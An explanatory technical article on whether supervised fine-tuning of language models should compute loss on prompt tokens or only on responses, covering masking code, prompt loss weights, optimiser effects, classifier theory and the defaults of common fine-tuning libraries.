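# Supervised fine-tuning loss on prompt tokens or only on response tokens

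## What the fine-tuning loss is and what masking the prompt changes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. Tokens can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers first train it to do this on a vast body of ordinary documents, a stage called pretraining. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a base model might follow with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

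Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a reference response, and train the model further on the joined text. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: system text (standing instructions from whoever runs the application), the user's instruction, and any input such as a passage to summarise. The response is the answer the model should learn to produce.

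Fine-tuning keeps the pretraining objective of predicting the next token. In pretraining, the model should learn to write every token, but after fine-tuning a user will supply the prompt and the model only has to write the response. So whoever writes the training code must decide whether errors on prompt tokens count toward the loss. The usual default is to leave them out, but studies disagree on whether that is best.

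### One example, token by token

The error at each position is measured by cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives an error of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss is the mean of these errors over many tokens. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of change in the network's weights that would increase the loss fastest, and shifts the weights a little in the opposite direction. During training, the model receives the true preceding tokens at every position and does not generate its own answer.

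Suppose the prompt is "Which planet is largest?" and the reference response is "Jupiter." The response ends with a special token that marks its end. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Part | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which | prompt | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| planet | prompt | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | prompt | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| largest | prompt | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| ? | prompt | 0.60 | 0.51 |
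| Jupiter | response | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| . | response | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| end of response | response | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The eight losses add up to 14.50, so the full-sequence loss, which is their mean, is 1.81. The losses on the three response tokens add up to 1.27, so the response-only loss is 0.42. The prompt makes up five of the eight tokens but 91% of the summed loss, because a model can't know which question a user will ask, whereas the question nearly determines the answer. Even a perfect model would have some loss on the prompt.

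Both figures describe the same model making the same predictions, so a lower training loss under one scheme is not evidence that the scheme is better. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building and training language models, recommends comparing the responses the trained models generate for instructions kept out of training.

In symbols, let $x_1, \dots, x_T$ be the tokens, $P$ the set of prompt positions and $R$ the set of response positions, with $|P|$ and $|R|$ their sizes. Write $\ell_t = -\ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ for the loss at position $t$, where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $x_t$ after all the tokens before it. The two mean losses are

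$$L_{\text{resp}} = \frac{\sum_{t \in R} \ell_t}{|R|}$$

$$L_{\text{full}} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} \ell_t + \sum_{t \in R} \ell_t}{|P| + |R|}$$

Nothing forces a choice between these two. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, study a prompt loss weight $w$, a factor on each prompt token's loss when each response token counts 1. One way to write the general form is

$$L_{w} = \frac{w\sum_{t \in P} \ell_t + \sum_{t \in R} \ell_t}{w|P| + |R|}$$

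Setting $w = 0$ gives the response-only loss and $w = 1$ the full-sequence loss. At $w = 0.1$, the loss in the example is (1.32 + 1.27) / (0.5 + 3) = 0.74.

Dividing by the number of tokens counted in the loss is a convention that not everyone follows. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, write their losses as plain sums. Including the prompt in a sum doesn't change how much each response token contributes, but including the five prompt tokens in a mean lowers the weight on "Jupiter" from one third to one eighth.

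### The mask in code

Training code usually excludes the prompt from the loss by changing its labels. The label at each position is the token the model should predict, and the code replaces the prompt's labels with a number that means "skip". PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses −100 by default in its *CrossEntropyLoss* function, according to its documentation. Positions with this label add nothing to the gradient, and the function averages the loss over only the remaining positions.

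For the example, with invented token numbers and an opening marker (number 1) in front of the prompt:

```python
input_ids = torch.tensor([1, 410, 922, 37, 615, 30, 788, 13, 2])
labels = input_ids.clone()
labels[:6] = -100        # opening marker and five prompt tokens

logits = model(input_ids[None]).logits[0]
loss = F.cross_entropy(logits[:-1], labels[1:])
```

`logits` holds the network's raw scores for every vocabulary token at every position. The last line pairs the scores at each position with the label one position later, because the network is predicting the next token. Without the third line, the code computes the full-sequence loss.

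Many libraries do this one-place shift internally, and Raschka warns that a programmer who shifts the labels again by hand can lose the first response token. This matters little in an essay, but if the response is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, the lost token is the answer, and only the end marker is left to learn from. He also notes that the mean can be undefined when every label in an example is −100, which could happen, for example, if a length limit cuts off a long prompt before the response begins.

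The skip label can only exclude a token from the loss or leave it fully counted. To give prompt tokens a fractional weight, the code has to get each token's loss separately and compute the weighted average itself.

### What the mask leaves in place

Unlike an attention mask, a loss mask does not change what each position can draw on. In the code above, `input_ids` still contains the whole prompt, and the model predicts "Jupiter" from the full question.

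The response loss also trains how the model processes the prompt. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer computes a vector for every position, and the attention mechanism lets later positions use the vectors of earlier ones. The gradient of the loss on "Jupiter" therefore flows back through the vectors at "planet" and "largest" to the weights that produced them. The same weights process both the prompt and the response. Response-only training can change how the model represents a question in ways that help it predict the answer, but it doesn't directly train the model to predict that "largest" follows "Which planet is".

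Masking also does little to reduce the computation that training requires. Raschka points out that the model still has to compute the prompt's vectors and hold them in memory, since the response depends on them. Only the final step, which converts each vector into scores for the entire vocabulary, can skip masked positions. According to the documentation of Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used fine-tuning tool, its default loss function does this and handles the remaining positions in chunks, which lowers peak memory use without changing the loss.

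### Template tokens, end markers and earlier turns

Software puts each training conversation into a fixed format called a chat template, which adds markers showing where the system text, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin and end. These role markers and the other fixed text that recurs in every example are called template tokens. A model soon learns to predict them almost perfectly, so if they stay in the loss, they add little to the sum but increase the number of tokens it is averaged over.

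Developers usually treat system text, tool specifications, conversation history and special tokens as part of the prompt. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model of the same name, does this and masks them all. Shi and colleagues' method, instruction modelling, computes the loss on both the instruction and the response but not on template tokens, so it is not quite full-sequence loss. The two losses could differ noticeably for very short examples, where the template may be longer than the question.

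The end-of-response token is an exception among the markers. Raschka advises keeping it in the loss because it teaches the model when to stop. He advises masking the marker that opens the assistant's reply because the application will normally insert it. In an exercise in Lambert's book, a base model with one billion parameters at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps on prompt-response pairs, with the prompts masked and the responses' end markers included in the loss, it gives concise answers and ends them properly.

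In a conversation of several turns, the loss can cover only the assistant's final reply, with all earlier text as context, or every assistant reply, skipping only what the user wrote. With the first option, developers can still train on the earlier replies by splitting a conversation into several examples, each ending at a different reply. Raschka would train on the assistant's calls to outside tools and mask the results, because the environment supplies them.

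The mask does not have to end where the prompt ends. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) describes training on negative responses as well as positive ones. For a negative response, the mask excludes everything from the loss except a closing tag that labels the answer as unverified, so the model learns to attach the label without learning to write the answer.

### The response-to-prompt ratio and the recurring datasets

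How much the choice of loss can matter depends on how long the prompts are relative to the responses. The response-to-prompt ratio is the mean response length in a dataset divided by the mean prompt length. Data with a ratio below 1 is short-response data, which Huerta-Enochian and Ko call short-completion data. The planet example, with three response tokens and five prompt tokens, has a ratio of 0.6. If the ratio is $r$, prompt tokens make up $1/(1+r)$ of all tokens and, under full-sequence loss, the same share of the terms in the mean. In Raschka's example of a 1,000-token prompt with a 50-token response, the ratio is 0.05 and about 95% of the terms come from the prompt.

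Four datasets show how wide the range is. The lengths come from Shi and colleagues, and the last column follows from them by arithmetic.

| Dataset | Examples | Mean prompt length | Mean response length | Ratio | Prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,030 | 41.7 | 442.8 | 10.6 | 9% |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 18.6 | 45.2 | 2.4 | 29% |
| Tülu 2 | 326,181 | 197.6 | 343.6 | 1.7 | 37% |
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 217.0 | 8.2 | 0.04 | 96% |

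Alpaca is a Stanford collection of short instructions with short answers. LIMA is a small, curated set with long answers in a consistent style. It was meant to show that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and needs few examples to learn how to respond. Tülu 2 is a large, varied collection. Less MMLU Chat consists of examples that an automatic method selected as influential from two older collections, Flan V2 and Dolly.

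These ratios are approximate. Huerta-Enochian and Ko report 3.27 for Alpaca, while Shi and colleagues report 2.43, probably because the two teams measured length differently. The ratio can differ far more between versions of a dataset. Huerta-Enochian and Ko also use a cleaned edition of Alpaca with a ratio of 7.83 and a rearranged edition, AlpacaDataShort, with a ratio of 0.08.

### The recurring tests

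Four tests come up repeatedly in work on prompt loss.

- MMLU poses multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, with four options each, and reports the share of correct answers.
- AlpacaEval has 805 open-ended instructions. A judge, itself a language model, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is the win rate. In version 1.0 the judge is GPT-4 and the baseline is text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model; version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as judge and stronger baseline answers.
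- MT-Bench consists of two-turn conversations, which a GPT-4 judge grades on a scale of one to ten.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and counts how many the model obeys.

AlpacaEval 1.0 scores need particular care because the judge tends to favour longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the original design did not control for length because human raters had shown a similar preference. In the later setup, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. A statistical correction for length narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

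*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) gives an example of a simple question for which GPT-4 preferred a needlessly long answer. Human raters also tended to favor detailed answers. They preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the baseline's in 10.8% of comparisons and its detailed answers in 61.6%, compared with 16.0% and 65.8% for the automatic judge. Longer answers may therefore win partly because they are more useful, but a change in the training loss that only lengthens a model's answers could also raise its AlpacaEval score.

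## How loss on the prompt changes the gradient

A language model assigns a probability to a whole example by multiplying its token probabilities together, first through the prompt and then through the response. Write $x_P$ for the prompt tokens and $x_R$ for the response tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(x_P, x_R) = \log p_\theta(x_P) + \log p_\theta(x_R \mid x_P)$$

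Full-sequence loss, apart from its denominator, is the negative of the left-hand side. Minimising it fits the joint distribution, which covers how often each prompt occurs and which response follows it. Response-only loss is the negative of the last term, and minimising it fits the conditional distribution of responses given prompts. In the planet example, the probability of the answer given the question is 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.28, while the probability of the question and answer together is about one in two million.

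A prompt loss weight $w$ between 0 and 1 blends the two objectives, since

$$w\log p_\theta(x_P) + \log p_\theta(x_R \mid x_P) = w\log p_\theta(x_P, x_R) + (1-w)\log p_\theta(x_R \mid x_P)$$

The choice of $w$ can affect the responses because the same weights predict both prompts and responses, and training has a limited number of examples and steps. With unlimited data and a network that could represent any distribution, $w$ would make no difference to the responses, because the best joint model contains the best conditional model. Nor would it matter if separate sets of weights predicted prompts and responses.

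### When the two parts help or oppose each other

Let $g_P$ be the gradient of the summed prompt loss and $g_R$ the gradient of the summed response loss. Leaving the denominator aside, training with weight $w$ follows $w g_P + g_R$. A small step of size $\eta$ against this gradient changes the response loss by approximately

$$-\eta\left(\lVert g_R\rVert^2 + w\, g_R \cdot g_P\right)$$

The first term is the improvement that response-only training would give. When the dot product $g_R \cdot g_P$ is positive, the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and the prompt loss speeds up learning of the response. When it is negative, the prompt loss slows that learning, and a large enough $w$ can reverse it.

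If medical questions come with medical answers, learning to predict the vocabulary of the questions probably helps with the answers. If users write hurried, misspelt messages and the reference responses are careful prose, the prompt loss trains the model to write like the users. The role markers may let the network keep the two styles separate, and the dot product could then be close to zero.

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) report indirect evidence that the prompt and response gradients may partly oppose each other. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on Tülu 2 with response-only loss and compared token probabilities before and after. The training prompts became less probable, while the probability of the responses barely changed except in Mistral. If a small step that lowers the response loss raises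 the prompt loss, the dot product of the two gradients is negative, and a small step from the same weights to lower the prompt loss would raise the response loss. The evidence is indirect because this reasoning applies to a single step, while the measurement spans a whole training run.

A prompt gradient $g_P$ that opposes the response gradient on the training examples isn't necessarily harmful. Developers care about responses to new prompts, so the more relevant dot product is between $g_P$ and the gradient of the response loss on examples outside the training set. If the prompt term mostly interferes with learning the peculiarities of the training set, it could slow the fitting of the training responses and still improve responses to new prompts.

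The size of each part matters as well as its direction. At the network's output, the gradient on the score of the correct token is its predicted probability minus 1. That is −0.95 for "largest", which has a probability of 0.05, and −0.20 for the end-of-response token, which has a probability of 0.80. Less probable tokens therefore have a larger effect on the weights, and prompt tokens tend to be less probable. Chatterjee and colleagues found that base models in every family they examined gave prompts a lower average log-probability per token than responses.

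Some of the gradient from prompt tokens is noise. Even a model that predicts the first word of a question with exactly the right frequencies has a high loss on that word. For such a model, the gradients from different examples cancel on average, but in a batch of a hundred or so examples they cancel only partly, and the remainder moves the weights at random.

The weight on a loss is an imperfect guide to its influence. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that when image models learn both to classify pictures and to model the pictures themselves, the gradient norms of the two objectives can differ by orders of magnitude. The paper rescales one objective by the ratio of the norms so that the mixing weight has a more even effect. The mismatch between prompt and response losses may be much smaller, since both are cross-entropies over the same vocabulary.

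### The prompt's share of the loss weight

The share of the total weight that falls on prompt tokens is at least easy to calculate. If $r$ is the response-to-prompt ratio, the share is

$$\frac{w|P|}{w|P| + |R|} = \frac{w}{w + r}$$

The table applies this to mean lengths from Shi and colleagues for LIMA and Less MMLU Chat, and from Huerta-Enochian and Ko for AlpacaDataShort. Huerta-Enochian and Ko's fitted curve of benchmark scores for AlpacaDataShort peaks at the middle weight, 0.242.

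| Dataset | Mean prompt length | Mean response length | Prompt share at 0.01 | Prompt share at 0.242 | Prompt share at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 41.7 | 442.8 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 8.6% |
| AlpacaDataShort | 179.3 | 14.6 | 10.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Less MMLU Chat | 217.0 | 8.2 | 20.8% | 86.4% | 96.3% |

Full-sequence loss changes training only slightly for LIMA, where responses keep about 91% of the weight. For Less MMLU Chat, responses keep under 4%, so fine-tuning becomes close to continued pretraining on prompts.

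A small prompt loss weight can still put most of the emphasis on prompts. Prompts and responses receive equal total weight when $w = r$, which is about 0.08 for AlpacaDataShort. At $w = 0.242$, prompts in that dataset receive three quarters of the total weight. Giving LIMA's prompts the same 75% share would require a $w$ of about 32, so a prompt loss weight is hard to interpret without the dataset's ratio $r$.

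Prompt lengths in Less MMLU Chat also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 302 tokens and a mean of 217. Some examples must have prompts far longer than the mean, and their responses make up an even smaller part of the text.

### What the denominator does

When the loss is a mean over tokens, adding the prompt also shrinks each response token's contribution, as it did for "Jupiter". Going from response-only to full-sequence loss divides that contribution by 27 in Less MMLU Chat, 13 in AlpacaDataShort and 1.09 in LIMA. Under plain gradient descent, this would be like dividing the learning rate for responses by that factor and adding a prompt term to the gradient.

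Formulas differ in how they count fractionally weighted tokens in the denominator. The formula for $L_w$ in the previous section counts each prompt token as $w$ of a token, so the response term shrinks gradually as $w$ rises. Chatterjee and colleagues use separate weights for prompts and responses and divide by the number of tokens with nonzero weight, so any prompt weight above zero adds every prompt token to the denominator in full. For data like AlpacaDataShort, raising the prompt weight from 0 to 0.01 would divide the response term by 13 under their formula and by 1.12 under $L_w$. Huerta-Enochian and Ko do not state which denominator they use.

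The gradient also depends on whether the code averages the loss over all tokens in the batch or within each example first and then across examples. For example, a batch might contain two 10-token responses, one to a 10-token prompt and the other to a 1,000-token prompt. If the code pools all the tokens, every response token counts equally. If it averages within each example first, full-sequence loss gives each response token a weight of 1/40 in the first example and 1/2,020 in the second, so the response to the short prompt counts about 50 times as much. With response-only loss, the two responses would count equally under either method.

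Training code may average the loss within each example. Graphics processors (GPUs) can often fit only one long example at a time, so the code commonly adds up gradients from several passes before updating the weights. Shi and colleagues, for instance, process one example per GPU and accumulate gradients to a batch of 128. If such code averages the loss on each pass, adding the prompt loss also changes the relative weight of each example. An experimenter could mistake the effect of that reweighting for an effect of learning from prompts.

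### Why Adam nearly cancels a constant factor

If a change in the denominator multiplies the whole loss by the same factor at every step, it usually makes little difference, because most fine-tuning uses the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight in the network, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, it changes the weight by

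$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by a constant $c$ multiplies every gradient by $c$, so $m$ becomes $cm$ and $\sqrt{v}$ becomes $c\sqrt{v}$. The step is then

$$-\eta\,\frac{cm}{c\sqrt{v} + \epsilon} = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon/c}$$

If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the factor disappears, so summing the token losses instead of averaging them makes little difference as long as the number of tokens is similar from batch to batch.

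Adam cancels only a factor that applies equally to the prompt and response terms. It does not restore the response term to its former strength when the prompt loss is added, because $\sqrt{v}$ then reflects the prompt gradients too. Even if the code sums the losses, so that $g_R$ stays the same, large or noisy prompt gradients increase $\sqrt{v}$ and shrink the response's part of each step. The ratio of the prompt weight to the response weight matters most.

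Chatterjee and colleagues tried prompt and response weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in every combination except zero for both. These 35 settings contain only 21 different ratios of prompt weight to response weight. Five of the settings have a prompt weight of 0, so their losses differ only by a constant factor. For Mistral-7B trained on Tülu 2, the best of the 35 was one of these five, with a response weight below 1. Its average benchmark score was 64.69, against 63.69 for ordinary response-only loss. This gain can't come from learning to predict prompts, because the prompt weight was 0. If the optimiser was of the Adam type, the gain must come from chance or from the ways in which Adam isn't perfectly invariant to the scale of the loss.

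With gradient clipping, the scale of the loss can change how much each batch influences training. Many training programs cap the norm of the whole gradient, often at 1, before passing it to Adam. Suppose two successive batches give norms of 0.8 and 4. Clipping reduces the second to 1, so the two have similar influence on Adam's running averages. If the loss were ten times smaller, the norms would be 0.08 and 0.4, the cap would affect neither, and the second batch would have five times the influence of the first.

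Even a small $\epsilon$ can noticeably shrink the steps when gradients are small. In a model with 7 billion weights, a gradient with a total norm of 1 has a typical size of about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ per weight. Shi and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-6}$, which makes a typical step about 92% as large as it would be without $\epsilon$. If the whole loss were 27 times smaller, that percentage would fall to about 30%. With the common setting of $10^{-8}$, it would fall only from 99.9% to 98%.

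Rounding is a smaller concern in most current training. The 16-bit format bf16, which Shi and colleagues use, covers roughly the same range as 32-bit floating-point numbers, so scaling the loss rarely pushes gradients out of range. The older format fp16 rounds numbers smaller in magnitude than about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to zero, so programs that use it normally multiply the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then divide the gradients by the same factor.

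Adding a separate penalty to the loss, such as one for drifting away from the pretrained model, also breaks the invariance, because shrinking the cross-entropy makes the penalty relatively stronger. AdamW's weight decay doesn't have this effect because it acts on the weights directly rather than through the gradient.

### What classifier theory suggests about small samples

The gradient alone doesn't show whether fitting prompts should improve responses to new prompts. Statisticians have studied a similar question for classifiers, which assign labels to inputs. A discriminative classifier fits only the probability of the label given the input, just as response-only loss fits only the probability of the response given the prompt. A generative classifier fits the joint probability of input and label.

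Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised solving a classification problem directly rather than solving a more general problem first. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, showed that this advice can fail when examples are few. They compared two ways of fitting the same family of linear classifiers. In a spam filter, naive Bayes counts how often each word appears in spam and in other mail, treats the words as independent given the label, and combines the counts by Bayes' rule. Logistic regression instead directly chooses the word weights that best predict the label.

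With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well, because it converges to the best linear classifier and naive Bayes is also linear. But logistic regression may need a number of examples proportional to the number of input features, $d$, to get close to its best error, while naive Bayes can need only about $\log d$. Naive Bayes estimates each word's frequency separately, and the number of examples needed to make all $d$ estimates accurate at once grows very slowly with $d$. Ng and Jordan's result for naive Bayes requires a further condition. This condition holds, for example, when a fixed fraction of the features carries information about the label and the independence assumption is true. On 15 standard datasets, they report that naive Bayes was ahead on small samples and logistic regression caught up as the sample grew, as the theory predicts.

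Their analysis of logistic regression counts classification mistakes instead of using cross-entropy. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) analyses a surrogate loss, which is a smooth function that training minimises in place of the number of mistakes, and extends the result to more than two classes. It also applies the result to a setting closer to fine-tuning, a linear classifier on top of a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed.

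Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, put the trade-off in a more general form. They measure how far a model's conditional distribution is from the true one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected excess of the conditional cross-entropy over its minimum. With $N$ training examples, the expected error is approximately

$$b + \frac{v}{2N}$$

The bias $b$ is the error that remains with unlimited data, and the variance constant $v$ determines how much error a limited sample adds. The bias of conditional fitting never exceeds that of joint fitting, because joint fitting may lose some accuracy on the labels by modeling the inputs better. If the model family contains the true distribution, both biases are zero, and the variance of joint fitting never exceeds that of conditional fitting.

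Joint fitting has lower variance because inputs can carry information about the weights that predict the label. In the simplest case, a model has a single adjustable number that affects its predictions of both the inputs and the labels. If the inputs carry as much information about that number as the labels do, joint fitting has half the variance of fitting the labels alone, because it uses twice the information. The variance stays the same if the inputs carry no information about the number.

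Thiry and Guth illustrate a case in which bias dominates with invented constants, setting $b = 5$ and $v = 20$ for joint fitting and $b = 1$ and $v = 100$ for conditional fitting. With five examples, the formula gives an error of 7 for joint fitting and 11 for conditional fitting. The errors are equal at ten examples, and at 100 they are 5.1 and 1.5. By the same reasoning, prompt loss in fine-tuning would help most with few examples and might hurt with many.

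Hybrid objectives are meant to get some of both advantages. *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks* (2018) uses a single number to trade off cross-entropy on labels against the joint log-likelihood, much like a prompt loss weight. It reports that giving up a little of a trained classifier's predictive performance produced a far better model of the inputs. According to *Differentiable TAN Structure Learning for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2020), a hybrid often classifies better than a purely discriminative model because the generative term acts as a regulariser, limiting overfitting. Huerta-Enochian and Ko looked for similar effects in fine-tuned language models.

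Another type of hybrid has separate parameters for the joint and conditional models and penalises the distance between them. *A Geometric View of Conjugate Priors* (2010) explains that the model is purely discriminative when the penalty is zero, and purely generative when the penalty is infinite, because the two sets of parameters are then forced to be equal. *Hybrid VAE* (2017), however, argues that this doesn't suit neural networks, because the distance between two networks' parameters is a poor measure of how differently they behave. The success of some hybrids also doesn't provide a rule for choosing the weight. *Exponential Family Hybrid Semi-Supervised Learning* (2010) left open when a hybrid beats both pure approaches, and noted that most of the existing analysis covered only the limit of large samples.

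### Why the analogy is weak for pretrained networks

Naive Bayes uses the same word frequencies to describe the inputs and to determine the label, so learning about inputs necessarily improves the classifier's estimates. A language model predicts the prompt and then the response, and the two predictions are connected only through shared weights in a very flexible network. Learning to predict "Which planet is largest?" could help a great deal or almost not at all in finding the weights that produce "Jupiter", and the theory does not determine how much.

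The variance formula also breaks down at this scale. When the bias is zero, $v$ for conditional fitting equals the number of adjustable weights. For a 7-billion-weight model and LIMA's 1,030 examples, $v/2N$ is about 3.4 million. A model that guessed uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a total loss of about 4,600 on a LIMA response of average length. Thiry and Guth warn that their result is asymptotic and that the terms it leaves out could be enormous. They expect variance to dominate in large neural networks, which would favour joint fitting, but their experiments are on images.

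Fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained model, which has already fitted a joint distribution to far more text than any fine-tuning set contains, and the prompts in a few thousand examples may add little to it. Training typically stops after a few passes through the data; Chatterjee and colleagues made between one and five. The theory is about the weights that minimise each loss, but a short run may end far from either minimum. How far and in which direction the weights move could then matter more than where they would eventually settle.

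Finally, the theory assumes that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, and it measures how well the model predicts the label. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use new kinds of instructions and grade whole answers that the model generates from its own earlier tokens. A lower conditional loss therefore doesn't guarantee a better grade on these benchmarks.

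## What training software and published recipes do

Theory does not determine the best weight for prompt loss, and most developers set it to zero. Their choice shows what experienced people expect to work, but it is weak evidence about what works best, because programmers copy defaults from one another, few users change them, and the label usually used to skip tokens can't give them a fractional weight. One large fine-tuning service did use a fractional weight for a time.

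### OpenAI's prompt loss weight

OpenAI's early fine-tuning service let customers train its GPT-3 models on prompts paired with "completions" (responses). The `prompt_loss_weight` setting defaulted to 0.01, so the models trained lightly on prompts unless customers changed it. OpenAI's description of the setting is preserved in Huerta-Enochian and Ko's paper and in pub.dev's *CreateFineTune class*, the documentation of a third-party programming library. According to OpenAI, some loss on the prompt "can add a stabilizing effect to training when completions are short". It also suggested lowering the weight when prompts were extremely long relative to completions, to avoid overemphasizing the prompt.

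These two pieces of advice can conflict, because short completions and relatively long prompts often occur in the same dataset. Suppose a customer trains a model to sort 500-token emails into two categories, each named by a single token. At the default prompt weight of 0.01, the prompt would have counted as 5 tokens against 1 for the response, or 83% of the total weight. For Alpaca, with a response-to-prompt length ratio of 3.27, the same setting would have given prompts only 0.3%.

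OpenAI's description doesn't explain why a small prompt weight would stabilize training. One possibility is that when each response is one token long, the loss has so few terms that it varies widely between batches, and adding many lightly weighted prompt tokens smooths it. Huerta-Enochian and Ko found no study supporting the claim, and after running their own tests, they doubted that steadier training explained the benefit of a small weight.

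Huerta-Enochian and Ko list four studies that mention the setting, with weights from 0 to 0.5. Two of the studies compared different values, and one chose 0 while the other chose 0.5. Another provider, BLoomAI, offered the same parameter with the same default of 0.01.

OpenAI dropped the setting in early January 2024, when it retired the entire old fine-tuning interface, so the removal isn't good evidence that OpenAI had found the weight useless. Huerta-Enochian and Ko could find no stated reason for the removal, and they couldn't test OpenAI's own implementation. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* described only a switch on individual messages, with a value of 0 or 1. A developer can use it to stop the model learning from a poor assistant reply in the middle of a conversation, but not to give prompts a fractional weight.

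### Defaults in open software

Several free fine-tuning programs mask the prompt by default, including Axolotl (*Config Reference*), LLaMA-Factory (*Arguments*), ms-swift (*Command Line Parameters*) and torchtune (PyTorch's torchtune documentation). TRL, the Hugging Face library that contains the SFT Trainer, does so only for some data formats.

| Software | Documentation | Tokens in the loss by default | Setting that adds the prompt |
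|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | version 1.12.0, September 2026 | responses for prompt-response pairs; everything for chats and plain text | `completion_only_loss=False` |
| Axolotl | July 2025 | responses | `train_on_inputs` |
| LLaMA-Factory | July 2026 | responses | `train_on_prompt` |
| ms-swift | version 4.4, June 2026 | responses | `loss_scale all` |
| torchtune | version 0.4 | responses | `train_on_input` |

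None of the settings in the last column accepts a fraction for the prompt.

TRL's default depends on the format of the training examples. If each example has separate prompt and completion fields, the trainer masks the prompt. If each example is a list of chat messages, the trainer computes the loss on every token, including the user's messages and the template, unless the developer sets `assistant_only_loss=True`. The opening example in Hugging Face's documentation trains on Capybara, a set of multi-turn conversations, and doesn't set that option, so anyone who copies it will probably use full-sequence loss without having chosen it.

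A developer can also lose the mask by supplying a formatting function, a common way to combine fields into a single text. TRL then treats the data as plain text, even if it began as prompt-response pairs, and by default computes the loss on all of it.

Axolotl's *Dataset Formats*, a guide from December 2025, lists the label of every token in a short chat where the user says hello and then asks for the sum of 3 and 5. Of the 41 tokens, 9 are the user's words, 18 are masked template tokens, and 14 belong to the assistant's two replies, including their end markers. Response-only loss uses only those 14. If the loss covered all 41, the replies would make up 34% of the loss terms.

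Developers who want a fractional prompt weight generally have to write some code. TRL accepts a custom loss function, but passes it only the model's outputs, the labels and a token count. If the labels mask the prompt, the function lacks the target tokens for the prompt. If the labels include the prompt, they don't show where it ends, so the developer has to mark the boundary another way. ms-swift makes this easier because it can pass extra dataset columns to the loss calculation. It also has built-in rules that give some response tokens a weight other than 1.

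### What model developers report

Most published recipes mask the prompt. The original Alpaca project did so, and Huerta-Enochian and Ko kept its training code for the experiments that gave prompt tokens zero weight in the loss. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe joining prompts and answers into long sequences and setting the loss to zero on the user's prompts. Cohere masked the prompts for Command A. Hugging Face masked user turns and the results of tool calls for SmolLM3, an open model released in 2025.

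These teams had different data and aims, so their agreement probably isn't an accident. But it is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent experiments. Masking is one choice among hundreds, so a team can leave the prompt out of the loss because everyone else does and still build a good model. A few projects compared the alternatives before choosing, and their comparisons are stronger evidence than the recipes alone.

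### Earlier replies and tool results

When the user's messages are masked, the loss can still cover all of the assistant's messages or only some of them. ms-swift includes all of them by default in supervised fine-tuning. Its `last_round` option, the default for training from human preferences, includes only what follows the last user message. LLaMA-Factory also trains on every assistant message unless `mask_history` is enabled.

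Training on every reply gets more use out of each conversation, since the model has to process the earlier text anyway. But it can give early replies too much weight if a developer has split conversations into several examples. If a conversation with three replies becomes three examples, each containing the conversation up to a different reply, then computing the loss on all replies trains the model on the first reply three times, the second twice and the last once. Restricting the loss to the final reply in each example trains the model on each reply once.

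Earlier replies may also be unsuitable as targets. Touvron and colleagues wanted Llama 2 to follow an instruction, such as to play a particular character, throughout a conversation. They generated replies with the instruction attached to every user message, then removed it from all but the first. The earlier replies could then be inconsistent with the instruction, so the researchers set the loss to zero on all earlier turns, including the assistant's.

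Axolotl's documentation has changed its account of whether earlier replies are trained on by default. An older page, *Conversation*, says that Axolotl trains on only the last message if the relevant settings are left out. According to *Fix(doc): address missing doc changes*, a later set of corrections on GitHub, the default is to train on all assistant messages, and the user has to empty the settings to train on only the last. The same configuration file could therefore have trained on different tokens in different versions, which makes a recipe hard to reproduce if it is described only as using Axolotl's defaults.

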